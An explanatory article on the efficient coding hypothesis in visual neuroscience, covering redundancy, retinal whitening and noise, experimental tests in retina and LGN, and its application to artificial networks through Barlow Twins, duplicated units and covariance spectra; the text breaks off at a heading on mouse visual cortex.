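# The efficient coding hypothesis from visual neuroscience applied to artificial neural networks

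## What the efficient coding hypothesis says

The efficient coding hypothesis is a theory in neuroscience about why the cells that process sights and sounds respond the way they do. It holds that evolution and experience have tuned these cells to carry as much information as possible about what an animal normally sees and hears, within the limits set by the number of cells, their noise and the energy they use. The idea dates from the 1950s and grew out of information theory, the mathematics of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon had published a few years earlier. Most work on it concerns the early stages of vision, in the retina at the back of the eye and in V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process visual signals.

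Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also turn inputs into patterns of activity across many simple elements. Researchers who study how these networks work internally have borrowed methods from the neuroscience of efficient coding. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds a network's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this tool directly to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Researchers can test separately whether trained networks behave as the hypothesis predicts neurons do.

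### Neurons, units and trained networks

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses, called spikes or impulses. A spike is all or nothing, so neuroscientists usually describe a neuron's response by its firing rate, the number of spikes it produces per second.

A unit is an artificial network's counterpart to a neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, each of which takes its input from the layer before, and a network with many layers is called deep. If a layer has 500 units, its response to one image is a list of 500 activations, called an activation vector, which is a point in a 500-dimensional space.

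Training sets a network's weights. An image classifier, for example, starts with random weights and guesses the labels of its training images. Training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds the classifier works, but nobody has chosen what any particular unit responds to. Barez and colleagues observe that people specify how models learn, not what they learn. Interpretability research tries to determine what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does, which its outputs alone do not reveal. Much of this work asks which features (properties of the input that the network represents) a layer's activations carry, and in what form. Because this is a question about how a network encodes its input, a theory of neural codes may help answer it.

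The analogy has limits. A neuron uses energy to produce spikes, but ordinary training of an artificial network doesn't penalize activity. Spikes also vary randomly from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, while a trained image classifier normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same image.

### Entropy, mutual information and redundancy

Shannon measured information by surprise. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a certain outcome carries none and a one-in-eight outcome carries three. Entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes of a source:

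H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A unit that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a two-state unit can have. A unit that is on 10% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because it is usually off and so its state is easier to predict. Atick (1992) stresses in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* that the measure does not depend on meaning, so a rare message scores high whether or not it matters to anyone.

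Mutual information is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after observing X. If X is a stimulus and Y is a neuron's response, this uncertainty is due to noise. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much, on average, observing the response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus.

Redundancy is the information that one counts more than once when reading units separately. It is the sum of the units' entropies minus their joint entropy, the entropy of the whole pattern:

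Redundancy = H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ) − H(Y₁, …, Yₙ)

It is zero exactly when the units are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the states of some doesn't help predict the others. For two units, it equals their mutual information.

Shannon's broader measure of redundancy is 1 − H/C, where H is the information that messages carry and C is the channel's capacity, the most they could carry. Atick splits this redundancy into two parts and uses written English to show their sizes. With 26 letters and a blank, each symbol could carry 4.76 bits. Because writers use some letters far more than others, the figure drops to 4.03 bits, a loss of about 15% of capacity. Dependence between letters (H often follows T, but Q rarely does) lowers it to roughly 1.4 bits, a loss of about another 55% of capacity. This second part is redundancy in the narrower sense defined above, and Atick expected it to dominate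 in natural sensory signals too.

### How Attneave and Barlow used Shannon's ideas

Shannon had estimated the redundancy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, the psychologist Attneave (1954) did the same with a picture of a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk, against a white wall. Attneave divided the picture into 4,000 cells and had people guess the colour of each cell in turn, trying again until they were right. Blind guessing among three colours would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people made between 13 and 26 errors. From such errors, Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits, out of a possible 6,340.

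The picture was deliberately simple, so we can infer little about photographs from these figures. The locations of the errors are more informative. They were concentrated at contours, especially where a contour changed direction, because people could predict everything else from the cells they had already seen. Attneave concluded that a major function of perception is to remove some of this redundancy and describe the scene more compactly.

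*Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (Barlow, 1961) considers three possible functions for sensory relays, the places where one set of neurons passes signals to the next. Relays might detect "passwords", stimuli with a special significance for the animal, such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap. They might be filters that the rest of the brain adjusts. Or they might recode messages to reduce their redundancy. The first two functions involve discarding much of the incoming information. The third loses comparatively little, because what it leaves out can be inferred, just as a newspaper's readers know that the sun set last night without being told.

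Barlow then made the third answer precise, under assumptions he described as oversimple. He ignored noise and assumed that each nerve fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't in each short time slot. Capacity then depends on the number of fibres, the number of slots per second and the average rate of impulses. He let only the average rate vary, so reducing redundancy meant using fewer impulses. Common inputs should therefore produce few impulses, while rare inputs can produce many. The conclusion that neurons should have low average firing rates depends on counting the impulse rate as part of the capacity.

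### The hypothesis as an optimisation problem

Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, set out four things that anyone stating the hypothesis has to specify: how probable each input is, P(x); a model of how inputs turn into responses, with adjustable parameters θ; a limit on resources, C(θ) ≤ c; and a measure of how good the outcome is. In the classic hypothesis that measure is mutual information:

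choose θ to maximise I(X;Y), for inputs drawn from P(x), subject to C(θ) ≤ c

The hypothesis concerns natural inputs because a code that is efficient for one collection of images may not be efficient for another. The limit is necessary because a neuron with unlimited spikes could encode anything to any precision.

Three limits on neural codes recur in the literature: the number of neurons, noise and energy. A human eye has about 100 million light receptors but only about a million fibres in its optic nerve, according to *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*. Atick notes that removing all redundancy from a noisy system is a mistake, because redundancy is what makes it possible to distinguish signal from noise. Sources disagree about whether efficiency includes saving energy. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) includes the use of as few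 spikes as possible in the principle itself, while *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* defines efficiency in purely informational terms and distinguishes it from saving energy. The difference matters because a code can be free of redundancy and still keep half its neurons firing.

The choice of limit also determines which distribution of responses is most efficient. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, work this out for a single neuron without noise. If the response has a maximum, the most informative neuron uses every response level equally often. If the average response is fixed, the best distribution is exponential, with weak responses common and strong ones rare. If the variance is fixed, the best distribution is Gaussian.

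Information is also not the only reasonable quantity to maximise. Park and Pillow imagine an exam question with four equally likely answers. One encoder always narrows the options to two, which conveys 1 bit and lets a student answer correctly half the time. A second encoder indicates the right answer 80% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. Most students would prefer the second, although it conveys slightly less information (0.96 bits).

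Simoncelli (2003) argues in *Vision and the statistics of the visual environment* that the most fundamental problem with the hypothesis is that it leaves the input and output undefined. Researchers have to decide what counts as a natural image, which neurons should be efficient and how to measure their responses. The input and output are easier to specify for a trained network, because researchers can record every activation exactly and, if they have the training data, they know what the network has seen. The harder problem is the training objective. Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, not for preserving information about an image that is irrelevant to its label, so any efficiency in the informational sense would be a by-product.

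Researchers can train a network for efficiency directly. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built an 11-layer network in which each layer learns, without labels, to compress its inputs onto the directions in which natural images vary most. To test whether people could see what single channels of the last layer responded to, they asked them to match groups of images that drove a channel strongly or weakly. People were right 87% of the time for this network after it had trained on 10,000 images, 68% for an untrained copy, and 96% for a conventional classifier trained on a million labelled images, where chance was 50%. An efficiency objective can therefore produce recognisable features from little data. But ordinary training also produces them, so recognisable features are weak evidence that a network codes efficiently.

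### An example with two units

Two binary units might each be on half the time and agree 90% of the time. A new code could keep the first unit and replace the second with one that is on only when the original two differ.

| First unit | Second unit | Probability | Units on, old code | "Differ" unit | Units on, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.45 | 0 | off | 0 |
| on | on | 0.45 | 2 | off | 1 |
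| on | off | 0.05 | 1 | on | 2 |
| off | on | 0.05 | 1 | on | 1 |

In the old code, each unit has an entropy of 1 bit, so the separate entropies sum to 2 bits. The joint entropy, calculated from the four probabilities, is about 1.47 bits, so the redundancy is 0.53 bits. In the new code, the first unit still has 1 bit, and the "differ" unit, which is on 10% of the time, has 0.47. These sum to the joint entropy of 1.47 bits, so the new code has no redundancy. It also loses no information, because the first unit and the "differ" unit together determine the original second unit. The average number of active units falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

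Barlow described a similar recoder in 1961. With two input fibres and two output fibres there are 24 reversible codes. The codes that use the fewest impulses on average give the most common input pattern no impulses and the rarest two. If both inputs are rarely active, and the second is almost never active without the first, one output fibre of such a code signals that the inputs differ.

The recoding has not yet reduced redundancy by Shannon's wider measure. The two binary units could carry 2 bits, but they carry 1.47 both before and after the recoding. Atick explains that a code with independent units converts redundancy from dependence between units into redundancy from unequal use of each unit's states. This helps because unequal use is easy to see and exploit. If capacity is calculated Barlow's way, so that a lower impulse rate means a lower capacity, the Shannon redundancy falls from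 about 27% to 17%.

The recoding here reduces both redundancy and activity, but reducing one does not always reduce the other. Suppose the second unit is replaced by one that is on when the two agree. The pair is just as independent and carries the same 1.47 bits, yet the average number of active units rises to 1.4. The first version reduced activity because its second unit was off in the more common case. Compression can also increase activity. Suppose exactly one of eight units is on at a time, each equally often. These units are highly redundant, since knowing which one is on determines the state of the other seven. Three binary units can carry the same 3 bits with no redundancy, but each is on half the time, so the average number of active units rises from 1 to 1.5.

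In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, published forty years after the original paper, Barlow (2001) accepted this point. He wrote that redundancy reduction typically produces a code in which many neurons are active at once and about equally often. He thought such a code would suit a brain poorly, because learning requires estimates of how often things happen, and it is hard to count occurrences of something when no neuron responds to it alone. Anatomy also provided evidence against compression, since the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres while V1 has about a billion neurons. Barlow still held that the brain must discover the statistical structure of its inputs, but no longer that it does so in order to compress them. Simoncelli was less willing to accept the anatomical argument, because extra neurons add no redundancy if each carries less information.

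### Predictions to test

Four of the hypothesis's predictions about neurons also apply to the units of a trained network. They rest on different assumptions, so a network can satisfy one without satisfying another.

- Little redundancy. On natural inputs, the units of a layer should be close to independent. In early vision the simplest version is whitening, a linear change that leaves signals uncorrelated and equal in variance. Simoncelli considers full independence too much to expect of real neurons and suggests looking for a decline in dependence from one stage to the next.
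- Most sensitivity to common inputs. A unit with a limited range should spend most of it where inputs usually fall, so that a small difference between two common inputs changes the response more than an equal difference between two rare ones. Sensitivity is distinct from the size of the response, which Barlow expected to be smaller for usual stimuli. He also expected the code to change when the probabilities of the stimuli change.
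- Sparse activity. Few units should be active for any one input. Independence does not guarantee this, as the "agree" unit shows. The prediction needs a price on activity, or some other reason to prefer quiet codes, and the best-known evidence for it comes from models that learn sparse codes for natural images.
- Units with separate meanings. Barlow expected single impulses to stand for complex features of the input, and speculated that at the highest level very few neurons, perhaps only one, might be active at any instant. The far end of this line of thought is the grandmother cell, a neuron that responds to one particular person or thing and to nothing else. Atick hoped, more modestly, that independent elements would lie close to the patterns and objects an animal needs to recognise. The statistics may not settle the matter, though: in the two-unit example, keeping the second unit instead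 of the first gives a code with the same redundancy and the same activity, in which one of the units means something else.

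## Removing redundancy in the retina and early visual pathway

Neuroscientists have tested redundancy reduction most thoroughly in the retina, where they can control the input and record the output. Photoreceptors (cones, in daylight) convert light into electrical signals. After intermediate processing, retinal ganglion cells send spikes down the optic nerve. Most signals that reach V1 pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain.

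### Correlations in natural images

Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to be similarly bright because they usually belong to the same surface. Brightness changes gradually across a leaf or a wall and jumps only at edges, so a photoreceptor's signal can largely be predicted from its neighbours' signals. Atick cites 1950s studies of television signals that put the total redundancy above 90%. Barlow cites an estimate of 50–75%, based on how well people fill in missing pixels, but adds that computers can compress images tenfold or more, which suggests a higher figure.

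These correlations have a regular form. Any image is a sum of striped patterns called gratings. A grating's spatial frequency, f, is the number of light–dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and its power is the square of its strength, averaged over many images. In natural scenes, power falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. If every pixel varied independently, as in the static on an old television, power would be the same at all frequencies. Engineers call such a signal white, by analogy with white light, hence the term whitening.

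The power spectrum describes only the correlations between pairs of points. Atick's model of natural scenes includes only these correlations, so it has no edges or objects. A theory built on it can explain how the retina might remove pairwise correlations, but later stages would have to deal with any further structure.

### Matching a response curve to natural contrasts

A single neuron can also waste capacity if it uses some response levels much more often than others. In *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, Laughlin (1981) studied this problem in the large monopolar cells of the blowfly's eye. These cells respond to contrast, c = (I − I₀)/I₀, where I is the light intensity at a point and I₀ is the average around it. A cell that is too sensitive gives its maximum response to many different contrasts, while one that is not sensitive enough leaves much of its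 response range unused.

When noise is negligible, the most informative cell uses every response level equally often. Suppose that the response o = g(c) rises with contrast. Responses between o and o + do come from contrasts between c and c + dc, so P(o) do = P(c) dc. Setting P(o) to a constant, 1/o_max, gives:

do/dc = o_max P(c)

g(c) = o_max ∫ P(c′) dc′, integrated from −1 (complete darkness) to c

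The response to a contrast is therefore proportional to the share of natural contrasts that lie below it. A contrast that exceeds 70% of those the fly encounters should produce 70% of the cell's maximum response. The cell's sensitivity, the slope of its response curve, is greatest at the most common contrast.

Laughlin measured P(c) from horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, then recorded how the cells responded to sudden increases and decreases in light. The responses lay close to the predicted curve. This is a demanding test because the scans alone determine the curve's shape. But it covers only one type of cell, in bright light, and doesn't show whether neighbouring cells repeat each other's signals.

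### Whitening two correlated pixels

For a group of neurons, Atick proposes recoding the signals to make them independent, then applying a curve like Laughlin's to each one. Whitening, the simplest such recoding, removes all dependence between the signals if they are Gaussian. Otherwise, it removes only their correlations.

Take two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. Their scaled sum and difference are uncorrelated:

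s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1 + 0.9 = 1.9

d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variance 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

The pixels mostly rise and fall together, so nearly all the variation is in their sum. Whitening divides each signal by its standard deviation, multiplying the sum s by 1/√1.9 ≈ 0.73 and the difference d by 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16. For Gaussian pixels, this removes −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 bits of redundancy. It loses no information, because anyone who knows the two gains can reverse it.

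Rotating the whitened pair back gives one output for each pixel:

y₁ = 1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂

y₂ = 1.94x₂ − 1.22x₁

These outputs are also uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Each one is its own pixel minus a large part of its neighbour. Many ganglion cells do something similar. A cell's receptive field is the region in which light affects its response, and in these cells it has a centre and a surround with opposite effects. For example, light in the centre might excite the cell while light in the surround inhibits it. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* describes a common interpretation, in which the surround predicts the brightness at the centre.

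The calculation for a whole image is much the same. If the correlation between two points depends only on the distance between them, gratings of different frequencies are uncorrelated, just as s and d are. Let R(f) be the input power at frequency f and K(f) the gain that the retina applies. Atick looks for the gains that make the output power as small as possible without losing information, which leads to this problem:

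minimise ∫ |K(f)|² R(f) df − ρ ∫ log |K(f)|² df

The second term, weighted by the constant ρ, rules out the trivial solution in which every gain is zero. Setting the derivative with respect to |K(f)|² to zero gives R(f) = ρ/|K(f)|², so |K(f)| = √(ρ/R(f)). Since R(f) falls as 1/f² in natural images, the gain should rise in proportion to f. Contrast sensitivity measured in bright light rises roughly this way at low frequencies, but at higher frequencies it peaks and then falls, whereas complete whitening would require it to keep rising.

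### Why noise changes the best filter

Random variation in the number of arriving photons adds noise of about equal power at every frequency. Suppose this noise adds an independent variance of 0.1 to each of the two pixels. The sum and the difference then each contain noise with a variance of 0.1. After whitening, the signal variance is 1 in both, but the noise variance is 0.05 in the sum and 1.0 in the difference. The noise in the difference is as large as the signal because the gain of 3.16 amplifies signal and noise equally.

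Atick and Redlich (1990) worked out the best linear filter for noisy inputs in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*. Without noise, their theory is equivalent to Barlow's redundancy reduction, but with noise it leads to very different strategies. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) argue that the retina whitens its input only as far as the need to suppress noise allows.

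Atick's review gives a simplified version with two stages. The first smooths the input with a gain M that is proportional to √(R/(R + N)), where N is the power of the input noise. This gain is close to its maximum where the signal is strong and approaches zero where noise dominates. (The full version also includes blurring by the eye's optics.) The second stage whitens the result, taking into account some further noise, N₀, that arises inside the retina. The overall gain is:

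K = M / √(M²(R + N) + N₀)

Where the signal is strong, this is approximately 1/√R, the whitening filter. Where noise dominates, K is proportional to M, so the filter only smooths. The table applies the formula to the two pixels, with N and N₀ equal and no optical blur.

| Noise variance | Gain on sum | Gain on difference | Weight on own pixel | Weight on neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 3.16 | 1.94 | −1.22 |
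| 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.58 | 1.14 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.38 | +0.09 |

Each output subtracts the neighbouring pixel when there is little noise. When there is a lot, it adds the neighbour, because averaging two similar pixels cancels some of the noise. In a whole retina, the inhibitory surround should therefore weaken and the receptive field should widen as the light dims. Measurements in cats and monkeys fit this prediction. Their visual systems respond best to gratings of intermediate frequency in bright light and to coarse gratings in very dim light.

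The theory also predicts how human contrast sensitivity changes with the average light level. At low spatial frequencies, sensitivity should stay constant, while at high frequencies it should rise with the square root of the light level. Atick's predicted curves for light levels a factor of ten apart resemble those measured in people. He calls the prediction parameter-free, which is true of the effect of changing the light level, but he still had to choose several constants that apply to all the curves. The agreement is weaker for individual ganglion cells, whose preferred frequency shifts less with light level than the theory predicts.

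Red and green cones have overlapping sensitivities, so their signals are correlated, and the difference between them is weaker than the sum. Atick's filter therefore preserves fine detail in the sum, which represents brightness, and more heavily smooths the difference, which represents colour. The sensitivity peaks of the two cone types are about 30 nanometres apart in a macaque and about 90 in a goldfish. Atick uses this difference in spacing to explain why the two animals have different kinds of colour-sensitive ganglion cells.

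Ordinary trained networks have no comparable internal noise, so noise cannot explain any redundancy in their layers.

### Tests in the thalamus and the retina

The same reasoning applies over time, since successive moments of a natural scene are also correlated. *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (Dan, Atick and Reid, 1996) tested this by showing films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recording spikes from 51 LGN neurons. Between 3 and 15 cycles per second, the power of the responses was nearly flat, deviating by only about a tenth on average. When the cats were shown flickering patterns with no correlation between frames, as a control, the average deviation was about a half, with more power at higher frequencies. The neurons therefore amplify faster changes by roughly the amount needed to offset the decline of power in natural scenes,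 rather than whitening any input they receive.

Whitening failed outside this frequency range. Dan and colleagues attribute the failure at low frequencies to the neurons' short memory (a typical response lasts less than 200 milliseconds) and suggest that noise makes whitening unhelpful at high frequencies. Their result is about the spikes of single neurons over time, so it doesn't show how much the signals of different neurons repeat one another.

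Doi, Gauthier and colleagues (2012) studied whole populations of retinal cells in *Efficient Coding of Spatial Information in the Primate Retina*. Using electrode arrays on three pieces of macaque retina, they measured how strongly each of several hundred cones influenced each of roughly 90 to 130 ganglion cells. They then calculated the ideal connections, which would transmit the most information about natural images with the same number of cells, total response variance and total squared connection strength as the real retina. The real connections preserved 59% of the information in the cone signals and the ideal ones preserved 75%, so the real retina was about 80% as efficient as the ideal.

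The ideal retina was still redundant. Part of a noisy neuron's entropy is just noise, so researchers usually measure redundancy as overlap in the information that neurons carry about the stimulus. By this measure, 87% of the information in a typical cone's signal was also available from other cones. Among ganglion cells of the same type, the figure was 29% with the real connections and 26% with the ideal ones. The total information equals the sum of what the cells convey individually minus the redundancy, so some overlap is worthwhile if it increases that sum by more than it increases the redundancy.

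Doi and colleagues also show that centre-surround receptive fields are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. Many different sets of connections are equally efficient, because rotating the outputs (as in going from s and d to y₁ and y₂) changes neither the information nor the resources used. The researchers therefore tested how the similarity between two cones' outgoing connections depends on the distance between the cones, a relationship that all the efficient solutions share. The average pattern matched the prediction, though the real connections varied more.

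The efficiency figure applies to a linear model of the retina viewing still images, with assumed amounts of Gaussian noise, and not to the information in the actual spikes. High efficiency also does not imply that the retina has a mechanism for maximising information. In a simulation, simple rules that kept response variances and connection strengths constant and prohibited long-distance connections achieved 82% of the ideal. An artificial network could likewise learn a fairly efficient code without being trained for efficiency.

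### Redundancy among ganglion cells

Direct measurements from spikes are less favourable. For *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) showed natural films to isolated salamander retinas and compared 1,838 pairs of ganglion cells. They calculated the following fraction, where A and B are the two cells' responses and S is the stimulus:

[I(A;S) + I(B;S) − I(A,B;S)] / min{I(A;S), I(B;S)}

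The redundancy between two cells is 0 if they provide independent information, and 1 if one of them adds nothing to the other. Most pairs were close to independent, but some nearby pairs reached about 0.5. About 40% of nearby pairs were above 0.05, and those pairs averaged 0.14.

Modest overlaps between ganglion cells add up because each cell has many neighbours. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that a typical ganglion cell shares information with more than 100 others, and that the population represents each piece of visual information about ten times. They found almost the same redundancy with a flickering checkerboard that had minimal correlations, so most of it must come from the retina's wiring.

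Puchalla and colleagues extrapolated the tenfold figure from measurements of cell pairs, assuming that overlaps are spread evenly across the population. When they counted only pairs with a value above 0.1, the estimate fell to sixfold. The tenfold figure is also hard to compare with the 29% from macaques, which comes from a different species and a linear model. Still, even sixfold repetition would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the retina's main purpose is to remove redundancy. The researchers suggest that repetition might help the brain correct errors or make important signals stand out, but they acknowledge that it may have no benefit.

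This redundancy might compensate for noise, but a more recent experiment casts doubt on that explanation. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, projected photographs onto isolated marmoset retinas and moved them to mimic the movements of a marmoset's gaze. OFF midget ganglion cells, which respond to decreases in light and have small receptive fields, were strongly decorrelated. ON parasol ganglion cells, which respond to increases in light and have larger receptive fields, were almost as correlated as the images themselves. The ON parasol cells also gave the most reliable responses of the four cell types studied, which is the opposite of what one would expect if their correlations compensated for noise.

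Karamanlis and colleagues trace the correlations to nonlinear processing within the receptive field. Neighbouring parasol cells tend to fire together when the eye lands on a patch with a lot of fine contrast, and models with linear receptive fields don't reproduce this. The whitening theory assumes a linear filter, so it could not have predicted the effect. The mouse retina showed a similar split between cell types.

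All three of these retinal studies used tissue outside the body. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that ganglion cells in awake mice are generally active even at baseline. This is hard to reconcile with a code that uses few spikes.

### From removing redundancy to using it

Photoreceptors greatly outnumber the fibres of the optic nerve, which is the usual argument for compression in the retina. Barlow's 2001 paper points out that this comparison exaggerates the bottleneck, because photoreceptors are much slower than nerve fibres and only a small proportion of them are within their working range in moderate or bright light. The ratio also varies across the retina. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* notes that the fovea, the central part that provides the sharpest vision, has about three ganglion cells for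 every cone.

V1 has many more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, which is harder to reconcile with compression. Barlow had hoped to solve this problem by counting the average firing rate as part of capacity, since V1 neurons that almost never fired would add little. But estimates of firing rates rose once researchers recorded from animals without anaesthesia, and he concluded that the cortex probably has more capacity than the optic nerve. If so, redundancy in Shannon's wider sense must increase, because the cortex cannot create information about the image. This could happen without V1 neurons copying one another if they form an overcomplete dictionary, which has more entries than there are inputs but represents each image with only a few of them.

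Barlow came to think that the brain should make hidden redundancy explicit and easy to recognise, instead of eliminating it. An animal can use the regularities that make sensory signals redundant to learn which things go together. Knowing a regularity is useful even when it is irrelevant to the task, because subtracting the predictable component makes the rest easier to detect.

On this view, the best code depends on what later stages do with it. Compression suits a cable, which only has to deliver a message, but it makes counting events much harder. Ten binary neurons can give each of 1,000 possible inputs its own pattern, but the simpler of two models by Barlow and the neuroscientist Tony Gardner-Medwin needs about 1,000 neurons to estimate reliably how often each input occurs.

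## How much redundancy remains in trained networks

Ordinary training does not reward a network for removing redundancy, but researchers can add a term to the training objective that does. Researchers did this in one well-known method and also measured what happens without the term.

### Training a network to decorrelate its outputs

*Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to train image networks without labels, named after Barlow. The network receives two distorted versions of each photograph, made by cropping, flipping, blurring or changing the colours, and learns to give the same output for both. This should teach it to respond to what is in the photograph and ignore differences in framing and lighting. But a network that gives the same output for every photograph also meets the requirement. Researchers call this failure collapse, and every method of this kind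 needs some protection against it.

Barlow Twins relies on correlations between output units. For a batch of photographs, let aᵢ be unit i's output for the first version of a photograph and bⱼ be unit j's output for the second, both measured relative to their averages over the batch. The cross-correlation of the two units is:

Cᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢbⱼ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bⱼ²), with each sum taken over the batch

It is 1 if the two outputs rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Training then reduces this loss:

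L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first part, the invariance term, compares each unit's responses to the two versions and is zero when they match for every unit. The part multiplied by λ, the redundancy reduction term, compares each unit with all the others and is zero when no two are correlated. Together they push the table of correlations towards the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Zbontar and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.005. The value is small because the table for a network with 8,192 outputs has about 67 million entries off the diagonal and only 8,192 on it.

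Both terms help to prevent collapse. An output that never changes cannot correlate with anything, so the invariance term penalises it. But that term does not penalise units for being copies of one another, so all 8,192 could measure only how much fur is in the picture. All photographs would then fall on one line in the output space, and any two with the same amount of fur would have the same output. The redundancy reduction term penalises this heavily. If all the units are copies, every off-diagonal entry is 1, which adds about 335,000 to the loss. The invariance term would add only 8,192 if each unit's responses to the two versions were unrelated. Decorrelated outputs have to vary in many directions, which keeps different photographs apart.

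To measure the effect, the researchers froze the trained network and trained a linear classifier on its activations to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 71.4% of the time when the network had been trained with the full loss, and 57.3% without the redundancy reduction term. Decorrelation therefore helps considerably, but the network did not collapse entirely without it, probably because dividing by each unit's spread already forces every output to vary. Without the invariance term, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance. Random noise is also decorrelated, so a network trained only to decorrelate its outputs need not learn anything about photographs.

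The invariance term in Barlow Twins discards information about position, colour and sharpness by design, whereas the retina in Barlow's account loses as little information as possible. The method also decorrelates only the outputs of the projector, an extra network on top of the main one. Users normally remove the projector after training and keep the 2,048 activations beneath it, which no term in the loss decorrelates.

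The Barlow Twins loss also does not remove every kind of redundancy. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) describes the redundancy reduction term as decorrelating outputs in pairs. Suppose two units are independent, each on half the time, and a third is on when exactly one of them is on. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet the first two units determine the third, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The same limitation applies to other methods that rely on decorrelation, including VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization). *Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022) reports that VICReg borrowed the mechanism from Barlow Twins.

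### Why ordinary training tolerates copies

Most image classifiers and language models have no term in their loss that penalizes redundancy, and for them a duplicated unit does not reduce accuracy. Suppose that a unit with activation a feeds the next layer through a weight w. If the network gains an exact copy of the unit and each of the two has an outgoing weight of w/2, the next layer still receives ½wa + ½wa = wa, and the network makes the same errors. Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of squared weights, but this need not discourage copying either. If the units replace negative sums with zero, each of the two can have the original incoming and outgoing weights divided by √2, which leaves the output and the total penalty unchanged.

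Some training methods make redundancy useful. Dropout, for example, adds internal noise, which artificial networks otherwise lack, by switching off a random fraction of the units at each training step. It is normally turned off after training. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculate that if every unit carries separate information and dropout removes a fraction D of the units in each layer, only (1 − D)ᴺ of the original capacity survives N layers. With D = 0.2 and five layers, that is 33%. A redundant code can correct the errors at each layer, so the network can transmit nearly 80% through all five.

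Neither argument establishes how much redundancy a particular network has. The covariance spectrum reveals redundancy both between pairs of similar units and in cases where one unit's activation is a weighted sum of, say, ten others. A search for similar pairs would miss the second kind.

### Reading redundancy from the covariance spectrum

The first principal component of a layer is the direction in activation space along which its activity varies most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The covariance spectrum lists these variances from largest to smallest. If a layer has 1,000 units but 990 of them are weighted sums of the other ten, at most ten components have nonzero variance.

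The two correlated pixels in the section on the retina, for example, have as their principal components the scaled sum, with a variance of 1.9, and the scaled difference, with a variance of 0.1. The pixels' redundancy is −½(log₂ 1.9 + log₂ 0.1), or 1.2 bits. For any number of Gaussian units that each have a variance of 1, the redundancy is −½ Σ log₂ λₖ, where λₖ is the variance of principal component k.

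Many measured spectra are close to a power law, in which λₖ is proportional to 1/k^α. A larger exponent α means a steeper spectrum, with more of the variance in the first few components. The table shows what different exponents imply for 1,000 components.

| Variance of component k | Share held by the top ten | Participation ratio | Entropy rank | Redundancy per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal (α = 0) | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 bits |
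| 1/k (α = 1) | 39% | 34 | 180 | 0.7 bits |
| 1/k² (α = 2) | 94% | 2.5 | 5 | 3.9 bits |

The participation ratio and the entropy rank both estimate how many components a layer effectively uses. The participation ratio is (Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ², where λₖ is the variance of component k, and strong components dominate it. The entropy rank is exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is component k's share of the total variance, and it gives more weight to weak components. When variance falls as 1/k, the two measures differ by a factor of five, so whether a network seems to use few or many dimensions depends on the measure.

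The last column assumes Gaussian units with equal variances, which real layers rarely have. Two uncorrelated units with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 have the same spectrum as the two pixels but no redundancy. The spectrum also misses redundancy that does not appear as correlation. The three units in the earlier example, where the third is on when exactly one of the others is, have equal variance along every component. A steep spectrum is therefore good evidence of redundancy only if the units have similar variances, and a flat spectrum does not prove that the units are independent.

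### The spectrum of mouse visual cortex

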